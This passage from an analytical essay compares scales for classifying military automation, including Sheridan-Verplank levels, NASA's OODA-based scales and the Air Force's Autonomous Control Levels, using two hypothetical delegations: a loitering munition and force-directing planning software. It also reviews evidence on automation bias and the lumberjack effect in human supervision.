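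DASH 3 followed in September 2025. Nellis Air Force Base reported that AI systems produced courses of action in under a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. For the best systems, 97 percent of these options were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the same standard. The Air Force compared the best systems with typical human performance, but the gap is still large, and it shows that software can already do the work that Delegation B requires.

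The figures measure the quality of the plans, not how well an officer would spot the remaining bad ones. The 2007 experiment gives some reason to worry that officers might miss them. So does a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

Advice can also change how many machines people think they can direct. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators followed most of a software agent's recommendations. On average, they believed they could manage 7.54 drones with its help and 6.83 without it. The study did not test these estimates.

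### Profiles of Delegations A and B

Delegation A has one task, attacking a vehicle, so it has one profile. Delegation B has two profiles because the software directs the force and a human approves the strikes. In the table, the software in Delegation B is assumed to combine reports from drones and people and to send its own orders. The numbers in parentheses are Sheridan and Verplank's levels.

| Stage | A: attacking a vehicle | B: directing the force | B: striking a target |
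|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: the munition searches the area | Medium: software gathers reports from drones and people | Medium: drones and people supply the reports |
| Information analysis | High: the munition classifies what it detects | High: software compares sectors and targets | Medium: software prepares the case and an officer checks it |
| Decision selection | High: the munition chooses the vehicle (7 or above) | High: software assigns units and orders the list (7) | Low: software proposes and an officer decides (4 or 5) |
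| Action implementation | High: the munition attacks | Medium: software sends orders and units carry them out | Low or medium: a launch follows only after approval |

The strike in Delegation B is at level 4 if a crew launches the weapon after the officer approves, and at level 5 if the software launches it after that approval. Combining Delegation B's two profiles would give an intermediate value for decision selection, which would not accurately describe either the software's control over the force or the officer's control over each strike.

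The four-stage model can therefore describe both delegations, and it can classify planning software that has no vehicle or weapon of its own. It can also show a change in permission, since the munition's value for decision selection would fall if it were ordered only to report vehicles, but only if the analyst grades the munition on its ordered mission rather than on what it was built to do. With either method, the profile would not include the 25 square kilometers or the 30 minutes.

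The model has no variable for how many forces a decision covers. Its values for Delegation B would stay the same if the software directed 2 drones, or every drone in the country, instead of 24. Its values for Delegation A would also stay the same if the commander launched all 36 munitions with identical permissions. In the Air Force experiments, the researchers likewise set the number of vehicles independently of the level of automation.

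A designer using the model could reasonably account for scale when assessing the consequences of a mistake. Sending 20 drones to the wrong sectors is worse than sending one, so a careful designer would accept less automation for the larger force. But the designer has to know the size of the force already, and the finished profile does not record it. A commander who later connected the same software to ten times as many units could keep the approved profile without anyone repeating the assessment.

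## The dispute over whether levels of automation are valid

A level of automation can be used to describe a machine or to predict how people will perform with it. "Level 5", for example, describes a weapon that fires only after an officer approves. A designer who expects officers to catch more mistakes at level 5 than at level 7 is using the levels to predict performance. Some critics argue that the scales describe machines badly, and others that the predictions fail outside the laboratory.

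### Objections to a single scale

The Defense Science Board, which gives the US secretary of defense independent advice, rejected levels in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy", found them of little help to designers and advised the department to abandon levels in favor of the task force's own framework.

The task force's main complaint was that levels direct attention to the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. A level also suggests that a vehicle can stay at one setting for a whole mission, but people and machines may divide each task differently and change that division during the mission.

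The board blamed a misreading of Sheridan's scale, which began as a way to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. The military services turned it into a development plan, with each level as a milestone. Programmers then concentrated on the functions needed to reach a higher level and neglected others, such as displays that show a commander what the machine is doing. The services had to add staff to fill the gaps.

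These are an expert panel's judgments, not experimental results. The panel thought the military used too little autonomy, and worried that talk of levels added to commanders' fears of machines acting without limits. It assured commanders that people supervise every system to some degree. This is true of the munition in Delegation A only if the decision to launch it counts as supervision.

In 2013 Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues published a list of "seven deadly myths" about autonomous systems. Two of the myths are that autonomy has a single dimension and that levels give development plans a scientific basis. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) quotes their warning that such myths "engender a host of other serious misconceptions".

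Shneiderman objects that a single line from human control to full automation makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. He replaces the line with a grid that has automation on one axis and human control on the other. A surgical robot can be high on both, because it lets a surgeon make more precise cuts. A land mine is low on both, while airbags and defensive weapons combine high automation with low control because nobody has time to intervene.

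Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its automated flight control system depended on a single sensor and was absent from the manual, and pilots had no training in how to override it.

The grid improves on the line, but its user still has to specify what the person controls. Delegation B could be mistaken for the ideal because it combines heavy automation with human approval of every strike, even though the approving officer does not control where the force goes.

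The four-stage model answers part of the board's complaint by giving each task and stage its own level, but some industries have still found levels hard to apply. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite several airlines that wrote rigid levels into their cockpit policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which do not fall into a single order from less to more automation. The airlines dropped the fixed levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

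At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. The car industry, by contrast, adopted a six-level scale for self-driving vehicles. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that this scale leaves out automatic emergency braking, although braking is part of driving.

### The prediction at stake

Supporters of levels of automation need the levels to predict results as well as describe systems. They predict that a higher degree of automation improves results while the automation works and makes them worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

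"Degree of automation" combines levels with stages. One system has a higher degree than another if it does more of the work within a stage or takes over a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only analyzing data. Some pairs of systems have no clear order, because there is no common unit for comparing a system that fully automates analysis with one that partly automates the decision.

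The explanation for the effect is that when software takes over part of a job, the person has less to do and turns their attention to other tasks. They then lose some situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. If the software fails, they have to work out what is going on before they can act, and they may have little time.

For example, a surgeon using a more automated navigation aid should operate faster and more accurately when the aid works correctly, but its errors should do more damage than those of a simpler aid.

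### The 2014 meta-analysis

The main evidence for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of 18 earlier experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. These include both of the early experiments on imperfect aids described in the previous section. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom published the meta-analysis, defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

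The experiments measured too many different things for a simple average, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by result. They treated conditions that did not differ significantly as tied. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is +1 if results always rise with automation, −1 if they always fall, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

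Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, and people do significantly better with high automation than with the other two, which are tied. Performance then rises with automation in two of the three pairs of levels. With the usual correction for ties, tau is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Tau would be the same whether high automation improved accuracy by 2 percent or 50 percent, so it shows the direction of an effect but not its size.

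| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages were in the predicted direction, although the workload result was borderline and individual experiments had conflicting results. In two of the 12 experiments on reported workload, workload rose sharply with automation.

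The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared aids for analyzing information with aids that recommended or chose an action. Their average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This seems to support keeping people involved in decisions, but the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, because the others did not test people after a complete breakdown.

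The researchers also found no degree of automation below which it brought benefits without drawbacks. Their results therefore give little support to the popular advice that a medium level is best.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* reports a flight simulation of weapon release that only partly fits the prediction. Pilots made the largest tracking errors under fully manual control, as one would expect from the model. If automation simply frees attention, full automation should also have produced the fastest responses on the monitoring task, but it did not.

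### Whether to repair the levels or discard them

David Kaber, who published a scale with Mica Endsley in 1999, examined the assumptions behind such models in a 2018 article. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber acknowledged that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results. He also thought that a model of how one person processes information might not describe people running a complex system, where teamwork and trust matter too. In his view, descriptions of levels have little value for design if researchers cannot connect them to observed performance.

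Kaber nevertheless wanted to repair the approach. He called for more finely divided models and thought designers should keep using the existing ones until they had a replacement.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, would consider discarding levels of automation even without a replacement. They doubt that finer divisions will help, because a model with more categories needs more data to test it. They quote a 1985 warning that the performance data designers would need to divide work between people and machines "do not now exist, and they probably never will."

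Jamieson and Skraaning also found that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In one, airline pilots in a full flight simulator did better with more automation while it worked, but in another, military personnel planning drone routes did worse. The other two found no significant effect on anything they measured. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the model may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but has little support for complex work.

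The four experiments are weak evidence in either direction. A tau of zero can mean that automation had no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. The drone experiment had six participants, and one of the two experiments without significant effects had three people at each level.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied to Kaber that researchers could address some of his concerns by simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others. A very simple version might keep only the boundary between aids that inform and aids that choose, where the meta-analysis found the strongest pattern.

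Endsley maintains that levels remain a necessary part of design because someone has to decide whether a program will advise, act after approval or act alone, and a scale gives designers words for that choice. This defense does not depend on the lumberjack effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning answer that designers also face choices that no level covers. When planning a highly automated nuclear plant, they had to ask whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that coordinated the rest, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with it. A headquarters using the software in Delegation B would face similar questions. If only one officer sees why the software sent 20 drones north, the rest of the staff are less likely to notice a mistake.

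### Tests in a nuclear plant simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among professionals. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant control room. They tested the plant's pressure relief system by following procedures on a computerized system. The researchers set that system to one of four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. In each scenario, a valve failed to close.

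Contrary to the predicted trade-off, the crews' situation awareness rose with automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the fault.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. In the experiment, the valve failed but the procedure software kept working, and software that helps a crew through a fault might well improve their response. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures.

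They also objected to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, crew members rated how important various readings had been. An operator may know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. When asked directly, the crews reported more "out of the loop" problems at higher degrees of automation, as the model predicts.

Another weakness was that the experiment had only eight crews. With that number, a standard comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference only if it is larger than one standard deviation, which is a very large effect. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect that mattered for safety. Each crew also met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so they had good reason to expect a fault in the later ones.

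In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their skeptical conclusion. They returned to the meaning of failure in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to test predictions properly. Their position has some merit. If the software in Delegation B received a false report of enemy ships and sent most of the drones to look for them, it would have worked as its designers intended, but the commander would still regard the result as a failure.

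Tao's experiments comparing paper, electronic and computer-based procedures for nuclear plants produced results closer to the model's predictions. At the high level of automation, operators performed well and had a lower workload, but their situation awareness fell. The two sets of results conflict on situation awareness, the measure most important to explaining the effect, so they leave open whether it holds in control rooms.

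### Why laboratory and field results might differ

Professionals bring years of knowledge to the task. A licensed operator may recognize a stuck valve from an odd pressure reading, whatever the software shows, while a student with two hours of training may have only the software to go on. Operators also work in crews, so one person can notice what another has missed.

Other differences give the student in an experiment an advantage over the operator at work. Experimenters often make automation fail several times in one session because they need enough failures to analyze. People tend to miss the first failure and do better on later ones. At work, an operator may see no failure for months and then face one without warning, so a laboratory result can understate the danger.

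Accident records show that expert operators can also lose track of what is happening when they use automation. Crews did so in more than half of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents in a 2019 catalogue. But these records cannot show how often automation prevented an accident, or whether more automation made such lapses more likely.

Competing work may also matter. The crews in the simulator were working through a checklist and had no unrelated task to distract them. An officer in Delegation B might be approving strikes, answering the radio and watching a map at the same time. The officer would probably have more expertise than the students in most of the experiments but more distractions than the nuclear crews, so neither body of evidence can simply be applied to a headquarters under attack.

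Display design is another possible cause. A NASA presentation accepts the lumberjack effect but proposes transparency as a remedy, which means showing people what the automation is doing and why. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes three studies that tested transparency with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. If transparency helps people recover from failures, two systems at the same level could have very different results when something goes wrong.

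How one automated aid affects people may also depend on another. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants in simulated air traffic control had one aid that highlighted possible conflicts between aircraft and another that was more highly automated. They were worse at detecting the second aid's failures when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to show them where to look. Having both aids could help if the highlighting stayed reliable.

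An officer checking a target list would be in the same position if the program that ranks the targets and the display that flags doubtful ones both relied on one faulty report. Grading each separately would not reveal that they share a source.

Researchers continue to use levels despite these problems. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) attributes the continued interest to economics, since companies developing advanced reactors need to consider running them with more automation.

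### What a level can tell people who write rules

A level can describe a system precisely enough to be used in a rule. If a military requires level 5 for strikes, its software must not launch a weapon until a person approves. Inspectors can test this by withholding approval and checking that no weapon launches. The dispute over the lumberjack effect does not affect such a rule, as long as the rule names the task.

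The same rule cannot ensure that the person approves carefully. A contractor could turn a level 7 system into a level 5 system by adding an approval button, even if officers then pressed it almost every time. The meta-analysis gives some reason to expect trouble when software recommends or chooses actions, but it cannot predict how many bad strikes a particular officer would stop.

To find that out, a military would have to test its own officers with its own software. It could put a few false targets among many real ones, give the officers their normal workload and count how many of the false targets they approved. For Delegation B, it would also need to deploy some units badly and see whether anyone noticed.

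Levels of automation are misleading when rule-writers treat a higher degree of automation as a measure of a machine's power. The meta-analysis ranks a system as more automated than another if its level is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. The munition in Delegation A is high at all four stages and neither part of Delegation B is, so Delegation A ranks above both parts.

A regulator who based scrutiny on this ranking would examine one munition more closely than software that directs 63 drones, munitions and missile batteries.

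## The OODA loop as a way to classify automation

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, divided a decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). These steps resemble the four stages of automation. Boyd applied them to whole campaigns as well as to single pilots, so the loop is useful for distinguishing Delegation A from Delegation B, as long as the analyst specifies whose decision each loop describes.

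### Boyd's loop and the usual drawing of it

In a dogfight, a pilot observes by spotting the other aircraft, orients by working out what it is doing, decides on a turn and acts by making it. The other pilot responds, and both start again. Boyd thought the pilot who decided faster and more accurately could leave the opponent making decisions that no longer matched events.

Boyd used the term "OODA loop" from at least the mid-1970s but never wrote down what the loop was, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an article on the website Slightly East of New. In 1989 he still described it as a straight sequence of four steps. He produced a fuller sketch only in June 1995.

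In Boyd's 1995 sketch of the OODA loop, which appears in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, orientation is the center of the process. The popular drawing instead shows four equal boxes in a circle. Orientation combines new information with a person's culture, inherited traits and experience. Boyd labeled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test", and drew feedback to observation. For example, a pilot who isn't sure whether an aircraft is hostile can decide to look again before doing anything else.

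The popular drawing also leaves out the arrows that run from orientation straight to observation and action, which Boyd labeled "implicit guidance and control". A trained pilot may turn away from a missile without comparing options, and expectations affect where the pilot looks. Some machines work similarly. If a munition attacks whatever its software labels a tank, the label determines whether it attacks, and there is hardly a separate decision to classify.

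### NASA's scale for each step

In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (2003), Proud, Hart and Mrozinski adapted the OODA loop for use as a design tool. They were developing flight management software for NASA's planned Orbital Space Plane, which would sometimes have to launch, meet another spacecraft and land without human intervention. They criticized earlier researchers for treating complete autonomy as the goal, when designers needed to know how autonomous each function should be.

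The team assigned every function to one of Boyd's steps and gave each step its own eight-level scale. Five of the levels show how the scales work:

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human gathers all data | Human does all analysis | Human ranks the options alone | Only the human can act |
| 3 | Computer displays all data unfiltered | Computer analyzes; human interprets | Both rank; the human's ranking has priority | Computer acts after human approval |
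| 5 | Computer filters the data | Computer interprets; human is the backup | Computer ranks and shows all results with reasons | Computer acts unless the human vetoes in time |
| 6 | Computer also prioritizes the data | Computer interprets and shows all results | Computer shows a shorter list with reasons | Computer acts, then informs the human, who can override |
| 8 | Computer shows the human nothing | Computer shows the human nothing | Computer shows the human nothing | Computer acts and allows no intervention |

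Designers choose a level of automation for each function by answering a questionnaire. The answers set two upper limits, one based on how far people would trust the computer and the other on costs and benefits, and designers use the lower one. If the savings justified level 6 but users would trust only level 4, designers would build level 4 or try to raise trust through testing and training.

In the first results, functions used during ascent tended to be more autonomous than those used in other phases of flight, because there is little time to act during ascent. Deciding tended to be the least autonomous step. Proud and colleagues had not yet calibrated the scoring, so the results showed which functions tended toward higher levels of autonomy but did not establish the correct level for any of them.

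These levels differ from Sheridan and Verplank's. At level 5 on the older scale, the computer waits for approval, while at level 5 on NASA's "act" scale, it acts unless someone vetoes the action in time. A weapons contract that specified "level 5" without naming the scale could therefore permit a weapon to fire when an officer did nothing.

### Marra and McNeil's rules for weapons

In *Understanding "The Loop"* (2013), the lawyers Marra and McNeil propose the OODA loop as a basis for regulating drones. They point out that debates about humans being "in" or "out of" the loop refer to Boyd's loop, but treat it as a single thing a person is either inside or outside. A machine may go through the loop thousands of times in a mission, once for each small task, and may depend on people at some steps but not others.

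They grade autonomy by independence (how rarely the machine needs its operator), adaptability (how well it copes with unfamiliar surroundings) and discretion (how freely it may change its plan). The early Tomahawk cruise missile was independent and needed almost no help after launch. But it was not adaptable, because it could fly only over terrain already mapped in its memory, and it had little discretion, because it could not change targets.

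Separating the steps lets lawmakers write narrower rules. A law could require a drone to observe for longer if its first scan suggested that children were present. It could also forbid a drone to shoot with more autonomy than Sheridan's level 5 allows, even if it were technically able to.

Marra and McNeil also suggest classifying loops by the action they end in. A machine might complete a loop alone if it only moves through empty space, while a loop that ends with a missile launch would need more human control. This would work well for Delegation A. But the software in Delegation B mostly moves drones and reorders a list, so a regulator who applied the rule literally could let it direct the whole force unsupervised.

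### Delegations A and B, step by step

The next table applies NASA's levels to both delegations. It assumes that the munition sends nothing back after launch, and that the planning software shows the staff its results and reasons.

| Step | A: the munition's loop | B: the force loop | B: the strike loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | 8: searches the area | 6: software filters and prioritizes reports | 6: software selects reports on the target |
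| Orient | 8: classifies vehicles | 6: software interprets the situation and shows its results | 4: software analyzes the target and an officer interprets the results |
| Decide | 8: chooses a vehicle | 6: software ranks possible assignments | 6: software has already ranked the targets |
| Act | 8: attacks | 6: software issues orders, which staff can reverse | 3: the weapon launches only after approval |

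NASA's "decide" scale covers ranking options and its "act" scale covers permission to carry one out, so the officer's approval of a strike falls under "act". In the four-stage profile of Delegation B, the same approval counted toward decision selection. A government's claim that "a human decides every strike" could therefore be true under the four-stage framework but false under NASA's.

Like the four-stage profile, these numbers leave out how many units the software directs.

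### A loop has no fixed size

Boyd saw the same pattern in events of very different sizes. Slides on his ideas by Slightly East of New (2010) list fighter combat over Korea, Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe and Germany's 1940 blitzkrieg as examples. A missile steering toward a target may complete a loop in a fraction of a second. The pilot who launched it takes seconds or minutes, and the theater commander who sent the pilot may take days.

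"The machine decides" could mean that a missile adjusts its fins, that a munition picks a truck or that software moves 24 drones. All three systems could have the same level of automation at every step of the OODA loop. Marra and McNeil recommend asking which loop and which steps a rule covers. To separate engagement authority from force authority, the rule must also specify how much of the force the loop controls.

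### Putting loops inside one another

Boyd's own work suggests a way to improve the OODA loop as a classification of automation. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) quotes Boyd's description of the fast rhythm of lower levels working within the slower rhythm of higher ones. A NATO meeting paper, *Interactive OODA Processes*, proposes a separate loop for machines and ways to combine it with human loops.

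When OODA loops are nested, the action that ends the outer loop sets the limits of the inner one. For example, a commander acts by giving a munition an area, a time limit and a type of target. The munition then runs its own loop within those limits, and its actions become part of what the commander observes.

| Delegation | Loop | Who decides | What the decision covers | Who or what sets its limits |
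|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Commander's | Human | Where, when and against what to use the munition | Higher headquarters |
| A | Munition's | Machine | One vehicle, within 25 square kilometers and 30 minutes | The commander, before launch |
| B | Commander's | Human | The goals of the coastal defense | Higher headquarters |
| B | Force | Machine | 63 drones, munitions and batteries, and the order of 50 targets | The commander |
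| B | Strike | Human | Whether to approve one attack | The software, which chooses what the officer sees and when |

In Delegation A, a machine works inside a human's loop. In Delegation B, the officer who approves strikes works inside a machine's loop, which is itself inside the commander's loop. The phrase "human in the loop" applies to Delegation B, but it doesn't indicate that the officer is inside a machine's loop.

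To classify a system this way, an analyst has to record the level of automation for each step, the units and engagements that each loop covers, how long its authority lasts, and who can stop it or change its limits. The analyst also needs to record how often a commander reviews the software's work. If the software reassigned units every five minutes and the commander reviewed its work every six hours, it would make 72 rounds of assignments between reviews.

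Nesting also makes feedback between the loops easier to see. Suppose enemy vehicles are spread evenly along the coast and each reconnaissance drone finds two an hour. With 20 drones in the north and four in the south, the force will report 40 vehicles an hour in the north and eight in the south. Software that didn't correct for the number of drones would estimate that the north held five times as many vehicles, and might send even more drones there.

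This problem also occurs outside software. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, Raska (2025) cites an expert on military AI who said that forces direct their sensors based on what they have already analyzed, and analyze what they already believe they need to know.

Real forces don't always divide neatly into layers. A drone might watch one target for the strike officer while also supplying reports to the force loop, so an analyst would have to list it in both. Johnson also argues that tactical decisions invariably have strategic effects, which is another reason for caution about dividing forces this way. The munition is permitted to strike only one vehicle, but if that vehicle belonged to a neutral country, the consequences would extend far beyond the munition's own loop.

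### Does the loop overvalue speed?

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that the loop encourages armies to value AI mainly for making them faster, and that this focus ignores the complexity of teaming people with machines and may discourage other uses of AI. An opinion column in The Cipher Brief, *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, shows the appeal of speed. It warns that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person performs the "decide" step, and that America's adversaries are moving toward machine speed faster than America is.

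Boyd's defenders reply that speed was only part of his theory. In Raska's interpretation, Boyd thought the real advantage came from disrupting an opponent's orientation until the opponent no longer understood events. The defense is fair, but Boyd did give readers reason to focus on speed when he wrote on one of his briefing charts that whoever "can handle the quickest rate of change survives."

The objection is weaker when the loop is used to classify automation, because NASA's scales do not treat faster as better. Speed still helps predict which safeguards a military will be tempted to remove. If an officer in Delegation B took two minutes to approve each of 50 strikes, the approvals would take 100 minutes. A commander in a hurry could replace approval with a timed veto, which would raise the "act" step from level 3 to level 4 or 5 while leaving a human nominally in charge.

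### Prediction, judgment and orientation

A more serious objection is that orientation involves both prediction and judgment, and machines are much better at prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay draw this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) and *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). Prediction fills in information missing from the data, such as whether a shape is a truck. Judgment determines which outcomes matter, given a person's goals and values.

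Suppose software estimates that a strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying a radar and a 60 percent chance of destroying a depot. If the commander values the radar at 10 points and the depot at 20, the expected values are 9 and 12, so the depot comes first. If the commander raises the radar's value to 15, its expected value becomes 13.5 and the radar comes first, even though the predictions haven't changed.

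Goldfarb and Lindsay argue from economics that as machine learning makes prediction cheaper, good data and clear judgment become more valuable, because predictions are of little use without them. War often lacks both, so they expect greater reliance on AI to make people more important. They do not prove that judgment will always need a person, and in a Georgia Tech article Lindsay leaves open whether machines could take over some or all of it.

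NASA's scales don't capture this distinction. The "orient" scale covers analysis, prediction and interpretation, but none of the scales records who decided what the outcomes were worth. In Delegation B, the commander might give the software a value for each kind of target, or the software might infer values from earlier campaigns. The software's levels could be the same in both cases, but it would have much more influence over the aims of the fighting if it inferred the values.

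Johnson goes further and argues that AI cannot reliably help people understand a strategic situation, let alone replace them. War produces few examples of the events that matter most, especially nuclear crises, and opponents change their behavior to defeat what a system has learned. People can form a new explanation when old patterns fail. Johnson expects limits on tactical AI to do little to contain its strategic effects, because software that selects and interprets information already influences human decisions.

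This last point applies directly to Delegation B, but Johnson's account of the technology is dated. It describes algorithms trained on static data that perform poorly even at routine tasks in combat. Software has since outperformed people at producing viable battle plans in the US Air Force's DASH tests, although those tests did not measure whether the plans' goals were worth pursuing.

Humans can also get orientation wrong. Marra and McNeil write that the crew of the USS Vincennes attacked Iran Air Flight 655 because they trusted a machine's mistake, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the crew overrode a correct identification. If Kahn and colleagues are right, a rule reserving orientation for humans would not have saved the passengers.

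### Boyd did not design a taxonomy

Some critics reject the loop altogether as unoriginal, too vague to test, or of little use above the level of air combat. According to Johnson, its defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders adapt, not as a rigorously tested model.

That answer defends Boyd's theory, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to write regulations with it. A taxonomy can be used for a purpose its inventor didn't intend if different people reach the same classification with it. The NASA team knew that users of its questionnaire might classify the same system differently, and suggested averaging several users' answers to reduce personal bias. Marra and McNeil accept that the steps overlap, so rules may not separate them perfectly. The loop works better as a checklist for finding out who controls what than as a precise measurement.

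### Orientation in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent writers give machines a larger role in orientation. Raska expects it to become "computational", with software continually updating its picture of the battlefield and the enemy. Singapore's armed forces have been testing a command system that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options. Raska warns that an enemy could attack this process by feeding it false information, and wants regulation to cover both weapons and the systems behind military decisions. He acknowledges that a fully AI-driven loop is still largely theoretical.

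*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) sets nearly the same limit on what AI can do as Goldfarb and Lindsay. Brenner expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting, but argues that nobody can rely on it for judgment. Secrecy, corrupted data and deception by other AI systems will often deprive AI of the information needed to prevent surprise.

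The US Army War College's online journal, War Room (2026), describes a "predict-act" model, in which software calculates an outcome with a confidence score and acts automatically once the score crosses a preset threshold. The model still involves human judgment, but a person sets the conditions for action in advance rather than deciding whether to act each time.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much changes in between. Suppose the munition in Delegation A has a threshold at which it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a military one. If ten civilian vehicles enter its area, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10 percent. If 500 enter, the chance is over 99 percent. A commander who set the threshold for an empty road would need to know that traffic had increased and have some way to call the munition back.

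## Autonomous Control Levels and other scales for groups of vehicles

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomous Control Levels are also based on the OODA loop but, unlike NASA's scale, they account for the number of vehicles. The lower levels describe a single unmanned aircraft, and most of the upper levels describe aircraft working as a group.

### The laboratory's scale

In 2000 a Pentagon initiative on fixed-wing aircraft needed a way to measure autonomy, so the laboratory developed the scale. The laboratory also needed a common measure to assess its own drone projects and decide where research should go next. Bruce Clough described the scale in a 2002 paper, *Metrics, Schmetrics!*

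Frost, Goebel and Celaya report in *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications* that Clough first had to decide what to measure, so he separated autonomous systems from merely automatic ones, such as autopilots.

The laboratory tried a measure from Los Alamos National Laboratory that rated simple robots on how well they could move, acquire energy and protect themselves. The researchers used it to plot an ant, a toaster and a human on one chart, but found it inadequate for drones. They then combined parts of it with work from Draper Laboratory and their own ideas. Their first version had three axes, which did not separate important issues, so they replaced the axes with four columns, one for each step of the OODA loop.

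The finished chart has eleven rows, from a remotely piloted vehicle at level 0 to full autonomy at level 10. Each cell describes what a vehicle or group must be able to do. At level 4, for example, an aircraft receives a tactical plan and changes its own route when events require it. At level 8, a group receives a strategic goal and achieves it with minimal supervision.

According to Frost and colleagues, the US Army found the chart useful for fairly large drones on Air Force missions, but its own drones were smaller and had to work in cities. Army analysts added questions for each level and column so users could check whether a drone met the requirements.

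The Pentagon also printed a simpler version, with a single label for each level, in its planning roadmap for unmanned aircraft.

| Level | Laboratory's chart | Pentagon's roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | (not used) |
| 1 | Executes a preplanned mission | Remotely guided |
| 2 | Changeable mission | Real-time health and diagnosis |
| 3 | Robust response to faults and events | Adapts to failures and flight conditions |
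| 4 | Adapts to faults and events | Replans its route on board |
| 5 | Multi-vehicle coordination | Group coordination |
| 6 | Multi-vehicle cooperation | Group tactical replanning |
| 7 | Battlespace knowledge | Group tactical goals |
| 8 | Battlespace cognizance | Distributed control |
| 9 | Battlespace swarm cognizance | Group strategic goals |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous swarms |

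The two versions put remote control at different levels, 0 on the chart and 1 in the roadmap. The chart's label for its top level could apply to a single aircraft, but the roadmap's level 10 is only for swarms. The roadmap's labels also describe different properties. "Group tactical goals" refers to the instructions a group can handle, while "distributed control" refers to where decisions are made, and a group could have either without the other.

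### From one vehicle to several

Between levels 4 and 5, the scale changes from measuring how well an aircraft manages its own operation to measuring how well several aircraft work together. Coordination requires new abilities, because the aircraft have to share their positions, avoid one another, divide the work and divide it again if one is lost. An aircraft can do all of this well and still lack many other abilities.

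Suppose one drone can fly through a city at street level, find a way around blocked streets and recognize a particular person in a crowd. Three simpler drones can only fly over open fields at a fixed distance from each other, adjusting when one slows down. Under the roadmap's labels, the single drone cannot be rated above level 4, while the trio could arguably be rated level 5. Yet most people would find the single drone harder to build, and its mistakes could do more harm.

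The order makes more sense as a forecast than as a way to classify machines that already exist. The roadmap plotted the levels against the years from 1955 to 2025, and engineers could reasonably expect to master single aircraft before groups.

NASA planners wanted aircraft that could stay at high altitude for days or weeks to track storms or relay communications. *System Analysis Applied to Autonomy*, by Young, Yetter and Guynn, reports that the program found the Air Force levels "too many and too nuanced" for these science missions. It adopted its own shorter scale of six levels, based partly on "hands-on time", the share of a pilot's attention that each aircraft needs.

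| NASA level | Description | Pilot's hands-on time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remote controlled | 100% |
| 1 | Simple automation | 80% |
| 2 | Remotely operated | 50% |
| 3 | Highly automated or semi-autonomous | 20% |
| 4 | Fully autonomous, single vehicle | Less than 5% |
| 5 | Collaborative operations | No more than 100% for the whole group |

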